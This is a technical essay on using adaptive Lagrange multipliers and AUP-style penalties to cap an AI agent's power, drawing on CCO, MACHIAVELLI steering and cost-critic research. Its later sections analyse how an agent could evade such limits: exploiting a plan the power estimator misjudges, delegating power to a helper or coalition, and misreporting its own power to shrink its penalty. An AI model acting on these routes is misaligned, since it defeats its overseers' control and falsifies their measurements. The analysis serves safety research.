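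Resets create another mismatch, because power that the agent gains in one simulated episode is useless in the next. Training therefore gives no information about what the agent would do with power that it could keep. Longer simulated episodes, with many tasks and no reset between them, would be a better test, but they would give the program fewer cost measurements for the same amount of computing.

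### Aiming below the limit

Several remedies keep the multiplier but change what it responds to. The simplest is to set the target below the real limit of 4. With a target power cost of 3, a broad iterate exceeds the target by 7 and a narrow one is under it by 1, so the agent follows the broad plan in one iterate out of eight. Measured against the real limit, the positive-part violation halves to 0.75 per iterate. The average reward falls by 11.75, from 29.5 to 17.75, as expected if λ is the reward lost for each unit the target is lowered.

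A margin has much less effect on the initial climb, which shortens only from 39 broad iterates to 34. With a target of 2, the climb takes 30 iterates, after which λ stops changing and the agent keeps to the narrow plan permanently.

The margin used by Zuo and colleagues shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t is the number of episodes, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. In their experiments, on random problems with 20 states, it kept violations near zero while two older methods oscillated. However, they multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative. As the margin shrinks, the limit also returns to its original value, which brings back the broad plan in a quarter of runs. A designer who worries about lasting power would do better to keep the margin fixed.

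### A separate multiplier for each state

A single λ applies the same penalty everywhere. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the agent can then be too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. Like Bohez and colleagues, they train a network to give each state its own multiplier. They define F(x) as a measure of future danger from state x, such as the discounted number of unsafe steps to come, and compute a target for each multiplier:

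λ_target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

The network then learns to match these targets. With ρ = 5, a state with λ = 2 and F = 3 gets a target of 17, while a state with λ = 0 and no danger ahead stays at 0. To limit power, we could count a step as unsafe when the agent's power exceeds 4. The rule would then apply no penalty to an agent in an ordinary office and a heavy one at the door of the control room.

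A network can make mistakes that a single number cannot. It may penalize safe states that resemble dangerous ones. This mistake could help limit power, because a new route to power might carry a penalty from the start if it resembles an old one. The network may also lose the penalty for a dangerous state once the agent stops going there. The agent would then have reason to return, which would cause further violations.

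The method also adds a quadratic penalty, which takes effect before the multiplier has risen. In the two-plan example, if the agent can mix the plans, a penalty of (ρ/2)(J_C − d)² on average power above the limit holds the first excess to 11.75/ρ. With ρ = 10, that is about 1.2 instead of 6. The next value of λ is ρ times the excess, or exactly 11.75, so λ completes its rise in a single update. The method also adjusts ρ during training. The penalty works this quickly only if the agent already knows how much power each plan brings.

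### Limiting the excess instead of the average

Under a limit on average cost, cautious runs can offset very harmful ones. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this by limiting the expected excess. If G is the total cost of a run and b is the budget for each run, the constraint is:

E[max(0, G − b)] ≤ ε

A run that stays under budget cannot offset another that goes over. The excess is never negative, so λ could not fall again without the small tolerance ε. The policy also receives a running total of the cost and trains on many budgets, so the designer can later change the budget without retraining it.

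The researchers tested the method on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks similar to Safety Gym. The table shows results for CarGoal1, in which a car drives to goals while avoiding hazards, with a budget of 25. Each row covers five trained policies, with 1,000 episodes per policy.

| What the constraint limits | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
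|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, no tally | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, tally and varied budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost, tally and varied budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess cost, tally and one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The second and third rows differ only in the constraint. Limiting the excess cut the share of episodes over budget by about three-quarters and the reward by 2%. The episodes that still exceeded the budget did so by much less. These figures are for trained policies, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantees yet.

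In the two-plan example, let b = 4 and ε = 0.06. The broad plan has an excess of 6, so the agent may follow it in only 1% of runs instead of 25%. But λ's initial climb takes longer. The penalty now applies only to power above 4, so the plans score the same when 100 − 6λ = 6, at λ = 15.67. From the low start, the agent follows the broad plan for 53 iterates before λ reaches that value. A high start therefore matters more under this constraint, and its effect lasts longer because each narrow iterate lowers λ by only 0.003. The table shows the first 1,000 iterates. The step size is 0.05, and the agent retains 0.1 of power from each broad iterate.

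| Limit on | Starting λ | Broad iterates | Retained power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power | 0.05 | 279 | 27.9 |
| Average power | 20 | 230 | 23.0 |
| Excess power | 0.05 | 63 | 6.3 |
| Excess power | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last row depends on a good guess, 20, which happens to be above 15.67. To guess well, the designer has to know roughly how much reward the agent could gain from power it has never had. If the broad plan earned 200, the balance would be at λ = 32.3, and the agent would follow the broad plan for its first 42 iterates.

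## What happened when an AUP-style penalty was tuned automatically?

Turner and colleagues chose the weight on the AUP penalty by hand. This can fail, as it does for the more capable agent in the two-plan example, which switches directly from doing nothing to the broad plan as the weight drops below 4. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) warns of the same jump in general terms, and adds that one can regard any such weight as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint. *Low impact agency* (2023) still describes using an impact penalty as a satisfactory constraint as an open problem, even for a designer who has the right penalty.

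*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) seems to come closest to testing automatic tuning of an AUP-style penalty. Its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), keeps the form of the AUP penalty and sets the penalty's weight with an update that looks almost identical to dual ascent.

### The score and the update

CCO doesn't train the agent. It chooses among actions that the agent is considering. In each state s, the agent scores every candidate action a for usefulness, U(s, a). Several other models, the evaluators, give each action scores of their own, q₁, q₂ and so on. One of the candidates is a baseline action, a₀. The penalty adds up how far each evaluator's score for an action is from its score for the baseline:

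Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The program then takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), or the baseline if there is a tie.

Suppose an action has a usefulness of 9 and the baseline has 5. Two evaluators score the baseline at 8 and 7, and the action at 3 and 6. These scores differ by 5 and 1, so the penalty is 6. The action is more useful by 4, so the program takes it only while λ is below 4/6, or about 0.67.

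In AUP, the q's are Q-values for auxiliary goals, so the penalty measures a change in the agent's abilities. In CCO, they can be any scores, including a language model's rating of how honest an action is, and the absolute value then makes less sense. If the two evaluators score an action as more honest than the baseline, at 10 and 9, it gets a penalty of 4 even though there is no reason to discourage it.

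After each action, the program observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which measures how bad the outcome was, and updates λ:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here the target α is the highest average loss that the designer will accept. The update comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), a framework for adjusting how cautious a system's decisions are. Its controllers calibrate the decisions directly, without first estimating how uncertain the underlying predictions are.

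With J_C in place of ℓ and d in place of α, this is the dual ascent step. But dual ascent usually adjusts λ during training, while CCO adjusts it after every action in deployment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also keep updating λ after training. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) applies their idea to programs that share control of a mobile network, and contrasts it with an earlier method that discards λ after training. Unlike the two methods that keep updating λ, CCO doesn't need an agent trained on many values of it, because λ only affects how the program compares finished scores.

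The more important difference for limiting power is that CCO penalizes one quantity and controls another. A CMDP uses the same cost in the penalty and in the update of λ, whereas CCO penalizes Δ but updates λ using ℓ. λ therefore rises when bad outcomes are frequent, and nothing limits Δ itself. If Δ measures power and ℓ counts rule violations, CCO limits the rate of violations, and the agent can still have a great deal of power as long as its violations stay rare.

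The formal version of the update also lacks dual ascent's floor at zero. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, every harmless action lowers λ by 0.005, so 200 in a row lower it from 0 to −1. The agent then gets a bonus for departing from the baseline until 11 actions with a loss of 1 bring λ back above zero. Overman and Bayati also use a version with a floor, which seems clearly preferable. Their guarantee still holds for that version, because a floor can only raise λ.

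### What the theorem guarantees

Let λ̄ be the largest value, over all states and actions, of the action's advantage in usefulness divided by its penalty:

λ̄ = max [U(s, a) − U(s, a₀)] / Δ(s, a)

At this value of λ, the penalty cancels the advantage of even the most tempting action. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, a baseline that never causes a loss, a positive penalty for every other action, and a starting value λ₀ no higher than λ̄ + η. After n actions, the average loss is then at most:

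α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / n

The proof starts by adding up the updates. Each one adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, so after n actions λ has moved by η times the total excess loss. Rearranging gives:

average loss = α + (λₙ − λ₀)/(ηn)

The same calculation linked the total excess during a climb to how far λ had to rise. To get the bound, we also need to show that λ can't grow forever. Whenever λ is at or above λ̄, the baseline scores at least as well as every other option, so the program chooses it, the loss is zero and λ doesn't rise. This means λ can pass λ̄ only in a single step from below, and no step is larger than η. So λ never exceeds λ̄ + η, and putting that value into the formula gives the bound.

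The argument doesn't depend on how states arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. Unlike the guarantees for dual ascent in training, it also doesn't depend on an agent learning well. To get this generality, Overman and Bayati assume a harmless baseline in every state.

For λ̄ = 0.9, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and 100 actions, the extra term is (9 + 1)/100, so the theorem bounds the average loss at α + 0.10. With a target of 5%, the bound is 15%, three times the target. After 1,000 actions, the extra term is only 0.01.

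A simple case nearly reaches the bound. Suppose the agent always chooses between the baseline and a harmful action that is more useful by 0.9 but has a loss of 1 and a penalty of 1. With a target of 5%, the agent takes the harmful action ten times in a row while λ climbs, then only four more times in the next 90 actions, for a total of 14%. Overman and Bayati use a case like this to prove that no analysis of this update can improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

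If the designer starts λ at λ̄, the extra term falls from 0.10 to 0.01. But to do that, the designer must know how tempting the most tempting action will be, just as they had to when starting λ high in training.

The theorem could cover a limit on power if the designer used the power cost as the loss. In the two-plan example, dividing the power cost by 10 gives a loss of 1 for the broad plan, 0.2 for the narrow plan and 0 for doing nothing, and the limit of 4 becomes α = 0.4. If the penalty is the power cost itself, doing nothing beats the broad plan once λ reaches 1 and the narrow plan once λ reaches 3, so λ̄ is 3. With λ starting at zero and η = 0.5, which moves λ as fast as the earlier step size of 0.05 did, the average power cost after n runs is at most 4 + 70/n. After 140 runs, the average is therefore at most half a unit above the limit. If the broad plan earns 100, λ̄ is 10 and guaranteeing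 the same margin takes 420 runs.

These are still averages, so the agent can alternate between the broad plan and a cautious one, as it did under dual ascent. The theorem also does not apply if the agent keeps its power from one run to the next, because doing nothing then has a loss above zero.

### Results in two text-based games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on two games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as evaluators, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss was the number of violations in the chosen action beyond that baseline. The loss was therefore zero when every option was equally bad.

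λ started at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and each game ran for 100 steps with ten random seeds. The table shows the violation rate followed by the average reward. Rewards aren't comparable between games.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone* | *Pendragon Rising* |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0%, 35.0 | 0%, 250.0 |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2%, 39.5 | 6.1%, 316.2 |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9%, 49.0 | 8.2%, 332.2 |
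| CCO, target 15% | 12.7%, 55.5 | 12.0%, 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5%, 54.0 | 30.0%, 435.0 |

The violation rates are much closer to their targets than the theorem requires. With a 5% target, the rates in both games end slightly above 5%, as expected when λ starts at zero and has only 100 steps to settle. The effect on reward depends on the game. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15% target did not measurably reduce reward, since the difference between 55.5 and 54.0 is well within the variation between seeds. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced reward by about a fifth.

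The results show that the rule can hit a target, but not that it beats a weight chosen by hand, because neither game included a fixed weight for comparison.

The loss also counted ethical violations such as deception and stealing, but not power, which the benchmark scores separately. Limiting these violations might also limit power in some cases. Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents in ten other MACHIAVELLI games and found strong positive correlations between seeking power and killing, harming or stealing from other characters. But power was negatively correlated with deception and spying, probably because the games often offer a milder violation as an alternative to a more serious one. An agent penalized for deception might therefore choose an option that gives it more power.

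The agent and the violation detector were both Claude Sonnet 4.5, run in separate calls. If the model fails to recognise some kind of manipulation, it may choose the manipulative action and then record a loss of zero. The detector's labels also determined the baseline, so the 0% in the first row is true by definition. The benchmark's own annotations could have provided an independent check.

Another problem is that the theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, but this loss is a count of broken rules, and one action can break several. In the benchmark definitions that Mujtaba and colleagues reproduce, every killing also counts as physical harm, so a killing alone can produce a loss of 2. The theorem applies only if the program clips the count at 1 or rescales it.

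Some losses do seem to have exceeded 1. If none had, the violation rate of 6.2% in *Hero of Kendrickstone* could have raised λ to at most 0.62 over 100 steps with a step size of 0.1, but the reported average peak at the 5% target was 0.82. In *Pendragon Rising*, the rate of 6.1% allows at most 0.61, and the average peak was 0.89. The simplest explanation is that the percentages count steps with a violation and that some of those steps had losses of 2 or more.

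The theorem can be repaired by changing the "+ 1" in its bound to "+ 13", because there are 13 categories of violation and one step can therefore raise λ by at most 13η. With λ̄ = 0.9 and 100 steps, the allowance grows from α + 0.10 to α + 0.22. Clipping keeps the tighter bound but treats a killing and a white lie as equally bad. This would be a serious problem for a power cost, because a clipped loss would not distinguish a modest excess of power from complete control.

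Overman and Bayati also report a software-engineering experiment in which the rate of bad outcomes stayed close to its target.

### Against a fixed weight

The paper's direct comparison with a fixed AUP weight uses a much simpler environment. An agent crosses a 10-by-12 grid to reach a goal, and eight species of animal live in the cells. Animals appear more often in summer than in winter, on a 50-step cycle. The penalty follows the AUP formula with eight auxiliary goals, one for avoiding each species, and the baseline is to stay still. The loss is 1 if the agent moves to a cell containing any animals, and 0 otherwise.

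A weight λ that suits the summer may be too heavy for the winter, so this environment favours a λ that can change. Overman and Bayati compared a fixed λ of 0.2 with a CCO target of 22.5%. The violation rates were almost the same (22.5% for the fixed weight and 22.9% for CCO), but CCO earned a reward of 70 over runs of 1,000 steps, compared with 62 for the fixed weight. CCO's violation rate also varied much less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1% compared with 1.3%.

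So the automatic rule earned about 13% more reward at the same violation rate. Whether it did less harm is another matter. The paper illustrates each method with a summer run and a winter run of 70 steps, and counts the animals harmed:

| Season | Fixed weight | CCO |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 88 | 61 |
| Winter | 19 | 55 |
| Total | 107 | 116 |

In winter, the agent with the fixed weight stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, while the CCO agent visited 36. Overman and Bayati defend the extra winter harm as the correct trade-off, arguing that the stakes are lower when each cell contains fewer animals. But the harm figures are already counts of animals, so the lower density is no reason to discount them.

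Four short runs can't establish which method does less harm on average, but they do illustrate that a yes-or-no loss leaves out how severe each violation is. CCO controls how often the agent enters an occupied cell, not how many animals it finds there. Similarly, if the loss were 1 whenever an agent's power exceeded 4, a power of 5 and a power of 500 would count as the same violation.

The grid also does not always meet the theorem's assumption that doing nothing causes no loss. Animals can appear in the agent's own cell, and by the paper's definition an agent that stays there then causes harm. The assumption is also unlikely to hold for an AI system that runs equipment other people depend on.

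Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. They recommend monitoring individual actions as well. An agent that disables its off-switch once in 10,000 actions has a violation rate of 0.01%, far below any target in these experiments.

### Steering power with a hand-set weight

CCO left the benchmark's power score out, but Mujtaba and colleagues had reported it in November 2025 for a method that also acts after training. Their steering works on probabilities. A trained agent assigns a probability to each action, and a classifier assigns another set of probabilities that favour actions without some unwanted attribute, such as gaining money or social influence. The program then mixes the two:

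π(a) = (1 − w) × P_agent(a) + w × P_classifier(a)

A person chooses the steering weight w, from 0 (no steering) to 1 (full control by the classifier), and it does not adjust to the agent's behaviour. The table gives averages over ten games and over agents that each steered away from a single attribute. An agent that acts at random has a power score of 100 and earns 12.0 points.

| Steering weight w | Power score | Game points |
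|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163.7 | 29.7 |
| 0.2 | 103.1 | 19.2 |
| 0.4 | 98.9 | 16.7 |
| 0.6 | 94.8 | 14.9 |
| 0.8 | 89.9 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 87.9 | 11.9 |

Light steering removes most of the extra power, but also about a third of the points. Steering harder reduces power only a little more at each step, and at full weight the agent plays no better than chance. The agent trained with a fixed penalty on harmful actions does better overall, since its power score is almost as low as under light steering and it keeps over 90% of the points. It learned to play well under the penalty, whereas steering interferes with a policy that learned without one. CCO might have the same weakness, since it also overrides an agent pursuing its own idea of usefulness, but nobody has compared it with an agent trained under a multiplier.

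The method worked better for some sources of power than for others. At full weight, social influence fell to 58 but money only to 92, and the reduction in money was not statistically significant. The classifiers for the four sources caught between 85% and 89% of the relevant actions, but they also raised many false alarms, which presumably account for some of the lost points.

A simple rule could tune w automatically, raising it while measured power is above a limit and lowering it while power is below. But in these games the rule could not hold average power below about 88, because w cannot exceed 1. CCO's baseline avoids this problem, since a large enough λ forces an action with no loss. To limit power the same way, somebody would have to find such an action in every state, and a classifier that only prefers less powerful options doesn't provide one.

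Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the steering, pushing the agent trained with the fixed penalty towards power. With a weight of 0.8, its score for social influence rose from 102 to 135. Being able to adjust a finished agent without retraining it is convenient, but it also makes the control fragile, because anyone who can change the setting can undo earlier training.

### Has anyone put a multiplier on power itself?

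No published experiment appears to use a multiplier to limit a measure of an AI system's own power. CCO adjusts its weight automatically but controls ethical violations. Mujtaba and colleagues measure power but set their weight by hand. Low and colleagues use multipliers on a learned cost, but that cost measures side effects.

The "power budgets" in papers on constrained reinforcement learning concern electricity. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses dual ascent to keep an underwater vehicle's average consumption within a budget. It replaces a fixed weight on the size of the vehicle's actions, a rough proxy for energy use, with a multiplier, λ, on measured consumption. Dual ascent adjusts λ to suit each vehicle and task. A designer would want the same automatic tuning for a limit on an AI system's influence, but influence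 is much harder to measure than electricity.

Researchers already have most of what they need for a first test. In MACHIAVELLI, they could give CCO a loss equal to the chosen action's power label minus the lowest label available, divided by the largest possible difference. The baseline would be the option with the lowest label, so the theorem's condition on the baseline would hold by construction. They could also retrain the fixed-penalty agent, which currently uses hand-set weights of 1, 1 and 2 for three kinds of harmful behaviour, and let a multiplier set the weight on power. Training other agents at a range of fixed weights, as Spoor and colleagues did for robots, would show whether the agent with the multiplier earned more points at the same power score.

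Such a test would still leave out any power that an agent keeps from one playthrough to the next.

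## What goes wrong when the agent estimates its own power?

In MACHIAVELLI, every scenario comes with a power label. Outside a game, something has to estimate the agent's power so that λ can be adjusted. This *estimator* could be a learned model, a separate judge or the agent itself. In the model-free version of AUP, the agent is the estimator, because the penalty comes from Q-values that it learns during training.

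The multiplier works well when estimates of the agent's power are noisy, but badly when they are wrong in any of three other ways. The estimates may be too low by the same amount every time. They may be accurate in general but wrong about the plans that the agent learns to prefer. Or the agent may influence them directly.

### Where true power settles

Let b be the average amount by which the estimator understates the power of the agent's current behaviour:

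estimated power = true power − b

While the limit binds, λ stops drifting only when estimated power equals d. True power therefore settles at:

true power = d + b

In the two-plan example, if every reading is 1 too low, the agent follows the broad plan in 37.5% of runs instead of 25%, and its true average power is 5. λ still balances at 0.5, because an error that is the same for both plans doesn't affect the choice between them, so a designer couldn't detect the error by watching λ.

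Random errors do much less damage, because they tend to cancel out. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati's paper on CCO, gives a bound for this case. Suppose the program sees each loss plus a random error of typical size s. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss after n actions is then at most:

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n + s√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

Only the last term is new. Without noise, the bound for the two-plan example was an average power of 4 + 70/n. If the readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 units of power, then at 95% confidence the noise adds 0.41 to the bound after 140 runs and 0.04 after 14,000. This addition shrinks toward zero, though more slowly than the 70/n that comes from λ's initial climb.

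The proof requires the errors to average zero whatever the agent has just done. If the designer knows only that no error is larger than s, the last term becomes s, which never shrinks. An estimator that is always 1 unit too low can therefore leave the agent 1 unit over its limit for as long as the system runs.

### A plan that the estimator misjudges

Suppose the agent discovers a third plan that earns 9.5 and has a true power of 10. The estimator gives this plan a power of only 3, perhaps because nothing in its training data resembled the plan. Its estimates for the narrow and broad plans are exactly right.

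The third plan's estimated power is 1 unit below the limit, so the agent can mix in some of the broad plan. According to the estimates, the best mixture follows the third plan in six-sevenths of runs and the broad plan in one-seventh. This mixture earns an average reward of 9.57, and its estimated power is (6 × 3 + 10)/7 = 4, exactly the limit, but its true power is 10 in every run.

The two plans score the same when 9.5 − 3λ = 10 − 10λ, which gives λ ≈ 0.07. With a step size of 0.05, λ cycles between 0.05 and 0.35 instead of settling at that value, and each iteration on the broad plan is followed by six on the third plan.

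The table compares this error with others in the same example.

| Error in the readings | λ at which the plans balance | Average reward | Estimated power | True power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Every reading 1 too low | 0.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Every reading half the true value | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Third plan read as 3 instead of 10 | 0.07 | 9.57 | 4 | 10 |

The estimated power is 4 in every row, while λ stays the same, doubles or falls almost to zero. When the estimates are accurate, a low λ means the agent has little to gain from more power. In the last row, λ is low because the agent has found power the estimator doesn't count. A designer who took λ as a measure of temptation would wrongly conclude that the system had become much safer.

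The reward is a better warning sign. With accurate readings, no mixture of the original plans within the limit can earn more than 7, so a reward of 9.57 is suspicious. But an agent that had found a harmless way to earn 9.5 with a true power of 3 would produce the same λ, reward and readings. To tell the two cases apart, the designer has to measure the third plan's power some other way.

Testing the estimator before training would not have helped much either. The estimator would have scored perfectly on the narrow and broad plans, and the designer had no reason to test a plan that nobody had thought of. Training then led the agent to exploit the estimator's error on that plan, because doing so added 2.57 points of reward.

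### When the evaluators miss an action

In CCO, estimates also determine the penalty on each action, which is the difference between the evaluators' scores for the action and for the baseline. Overman and Bayati calculate how heavy the penalty weight must be when those scores are imperfect. Let B be the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the baseline. Let κ* be the smallest penalty that accurate evaluators would give to any harmful action, and let σ be the sum of the largest errors that the evaluators can make. An evaluator can misjudge both the action and the baseline, so a penalty can be too small by as much as 2σ. The following weight is enough to rule out every harmful action:

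λ ≥ B/(κ* − 2σ), provided that κ* > 2σ

Suppose B is 4 and κ* is 6. The required weight is 0.67 if the evaluators are accurate. It rises to 1 when their total error is 1, to 2 when the error is 2, and to 20 when the error is 2.9. At an error of 3, the formula no longer yields a weight. Two evaluators that are each wrong by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale can produce that error. Heavier weights also penalize harmless actions that happen to differ from the baseline, so poor evaluators make the system less useful well before they make it unsafe.

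A second result assumes less about the evaluators. If every action's penalty is at least c times its loss, a weight of B/(cε) rules out all actions with a loss of ε or more. With B = 4 and c = 2, a weight of 4 rules out every action with a loss of at least 0.5, but lowering that threshold to 0.1 takes a weight of 20. If the result were applied to power, the evaluators could overlook small gains as long as they noticed large ones.

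Neither result helps if the evaluators give a harmful action exactly the same scores as the baseline. The action's penalty is then zero at any weight. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty.

A rising λ can push the system towards an action like this. Suppose one action is 5 points more useful than the baseline, with a penalty of 1 and a loss of 0.2, and another is 4 points more useful, with a penalty of 0 and a loss of 1. With a target loss of 0.05, the system takes the first action until λ passes 1, then switches to the second. The loss is now five times as large, so λ rises faster, but this only makes the first action less attractive.

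### Cost critics in constrained reinforcement learning

Researchers have found this problem even with costs that are easy to count, such as a robot's collisions. *Off-policy* methods learn from stored data, including data from earlier versions of the policy, so they need fewer new runs. They rely on a *cost critic*, a neural network that predicts the total future cost after an action. The policy is trained to lower this prediction, and λ rises when the prediction is above the limit and falls when it is below.

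Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* why the predictions end up too low even if the critic's errors average zero. When λ is positive, the policy favours actions with a low predicted cost, and a prediction can be low either because the true cost is low or because the critic has underestimated it. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 4, and the critic's prediction for each is independently equally likely to be 3 or 5. The lower prediction is 3 in three cases out of four and 5 in the other, so it averages 3.5. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction averages almost exactly 3. The critic also learns partly from its own predictions about later steps, so an underestimate in one state can spread to others.

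Noise in a measurement that only updates λ is harmless because the errors cancel out over time. But when the policy minimises a prediction of power, it selects for underestimates, which turns the noise into a harmful bias.

To check this, Wu and colleagues trained agents with a standard off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and an ordinary multiplier. They compared the critic's cost predictions with the average cost of 100 test episodes under the same policy. In their two example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent often broke the limit.

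They also point out that errors matter more in the cost estimate than in the reward estimate. A reward critic can be far off and still be useful, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. But λ rises or falls depending on whether the estimated cost is above or below a fixed limit, so even a small error near that limit can move λ in the wrong direction.

Underestimated cost remains a problem. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) cites it, along with exploration that ignores cost, as a reason why off-policy methods break their limits.

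### Pessimistic estimates

The usual remedy is to make the critic pessimistic. Wu and colleagues train several critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and use:

pessimistic estimate = average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

If three critics predict costs of 3, 4 and 5, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 0.82. With k = 2, the estimate is 5.6. The agent therefore avoids actions for which the critics' predictions differ.

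Pessimism reduces reward somewhat, because the agent also rejects policies that are within the limit but look uncertain. Wu and colleagues add a quadratic penalty that keeps the policy from swinging back and forth. The agent then collects more data near its current behaviour, so the critics' estimates there move closer together and the safety margin shrinks. Without pessimism (k = 0), the agents never settled within the limit on two of the navigation tasks, while too large a k limited the reward.

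They also tested the method on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where a bidding policy had to meet each advertiser's target return. The policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, the method still had a violation rate of 17.3%, though four alternatives did worse, at 19.5% to 23.1%.

Li and colleagues use a different form of pessimism. Each of their critics predicts a range of possible costs. The program pools these values and drops the lowest before averaging. With values of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, dropping the lowest raises the average from 4 to 4.75. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier method, MICE, which stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them so that the critic overestimates the danger there.

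Such methods need some experience of the danger. On a button-pressing task, Wu and colleagues' pessimistic estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, which they attribute to the rarity of costs in that task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't effectively control the costs incurred during data collection while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training. Large gains in power may be rarer than collisions, yet a designer would want the estimator to recognise the first one.

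Pessimism based on disagreement also misses an error that all the critics share. If they all give the third plan a power of 3, the standard deviation is zero, so the margin is zero too.

A partial correction has less effect than one might expect. Suppose pessimism raises the estimate for the third plan from 3 to 5. The plan alone would exceed the limit, but the agent can follow it in two-thirds of runs and the narrow plan in the rest, for an average estimated power of 4 and an average true power of 7.3. Raising the estimate to 8 lowers the true average to 4.7. Only an estimate above 9 removes the third plan from the mixture, because below that the plan still yields more reward per unit of estimated power than the broad plan.

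### Correcting the critic with measured cost

If the true cost is available after each run, a program can use it to correct the critic's predictions. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) does this in part of its method. When the critic predicts that an action will exceed the limit, SGPC tries small random changes to the action and trains the policy towards one with a smaller predicted excess. Before comparing predictions with the limit, it subtracts an estimate of the critic's average error, which is the critic's average prediction minus the average cost of recent runs. If the average prediction is 3 and the average cost is 5, the estimated error is −2, so a prediction of 3.5 becomes 5.5.

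Liu and colleagues describe this correction as a heuristic, since the two averages cover different states and different numbers of remaining steps. The correction also isn't applied when updating λ. That update still uses the critic's prediction for the adjusted action, although the agent takes the original one. λ may therefore be tuned for a safer policy than the one the agent is following.

The method did reduce costs. With a limit of 25, a point robot driving to goals had an average cost of 12.6, compared with 21.3 for SAC with an ordinary multiplier. But none of the three ablations that Liu and colleagues report removes the correction, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed.

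A single average correction would also work poorly for the third plan. If an agent follows the narrow plan half the time and the third plan the other half, the readings are 3.5 too low on average. Adding 3.5 to every reading raises the narrow plan's to 5.5 and the third plan's to 6.5. The average is now right, but the two readings are so close that the agent has little reason to choose the narrow plan.

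These researchers could count collisions in a simulator. Nobody has a similar count of power, so a designer would have to use another estimator for the "measured" side of the comparison.

### Power in the hands of a helper

A well-known objection to AUP is that its penalty measures only what the agent itself can do. An agent might set up a helper, such as another program, to pursue the agent's goal. The helper could gain a great deal of influence while the agent's own abilities stayed close to what they would have been if it had done nothing. As with the third plan, the measured power would be low even though the agent and its helper together had a lot of power.

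AUP's choice of baseline makes the problem worse. AUP compares taking an action with doing nothing for one step, and assumes in both cases that the agent would then pursue each auxiliary goal as well as possible. Once a helper exists, it keeps working whether or not the agent acts, so its later gains appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The penalty can therefore discourage the agent only at the step that creates the helper, and only if that step changes how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary goals.

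Defenders of AUP have suggested replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal, so that the penalty applies to any increase in the agent's ability to achieve that goal. A helper that pursues the same goal should then count as an increase. Critics reply that the calculation still measures what the agent could achieve through its own actions. If the helper also ensures that the agent's actions make little difference, the penalty will be close to zero.

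This argument concerns a very capable agent that searches widely for loopholes, and a trained system might not find this one. The argument still shows that a designer must decide whose power counts. Turner opens his thesis with two scenarios that he calls "implausibly specific". In one, trained agents form coalitions and take resources from people, who don't notice the collusion because they can't interpret large neural networks. A separate limit on each agent's power could miss a coalition just as it misses a helper.

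Measuring human power, as Heitzig and Potham do, would avoid the question of who holds the power, because people lose options whether an agent, its helper or a coalition takes control. But the estimator would then have to predict how all of these affect people, which is harder than predicting what one agent can do.

### When the agent reports its own power

Suppose the agent reports its own power after each run, and the program uses that number to calculate the penalty and update λ. At λ = 0.5, an agent that follows the broad plan and correctly reports a power of 10 loses 5 points. If it reports 4 instead, it loses only 2, so it gains 3 points by reporting falsely. For the more capable agent, λ is near 4, and the same false report gains about 24 points.

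When an agent honestly reports power above the limit, the penalty weight λ rises, so a false report would benefit the agent more. Agents with the most to gain from power therefore have the strongest incentive to misreport it.

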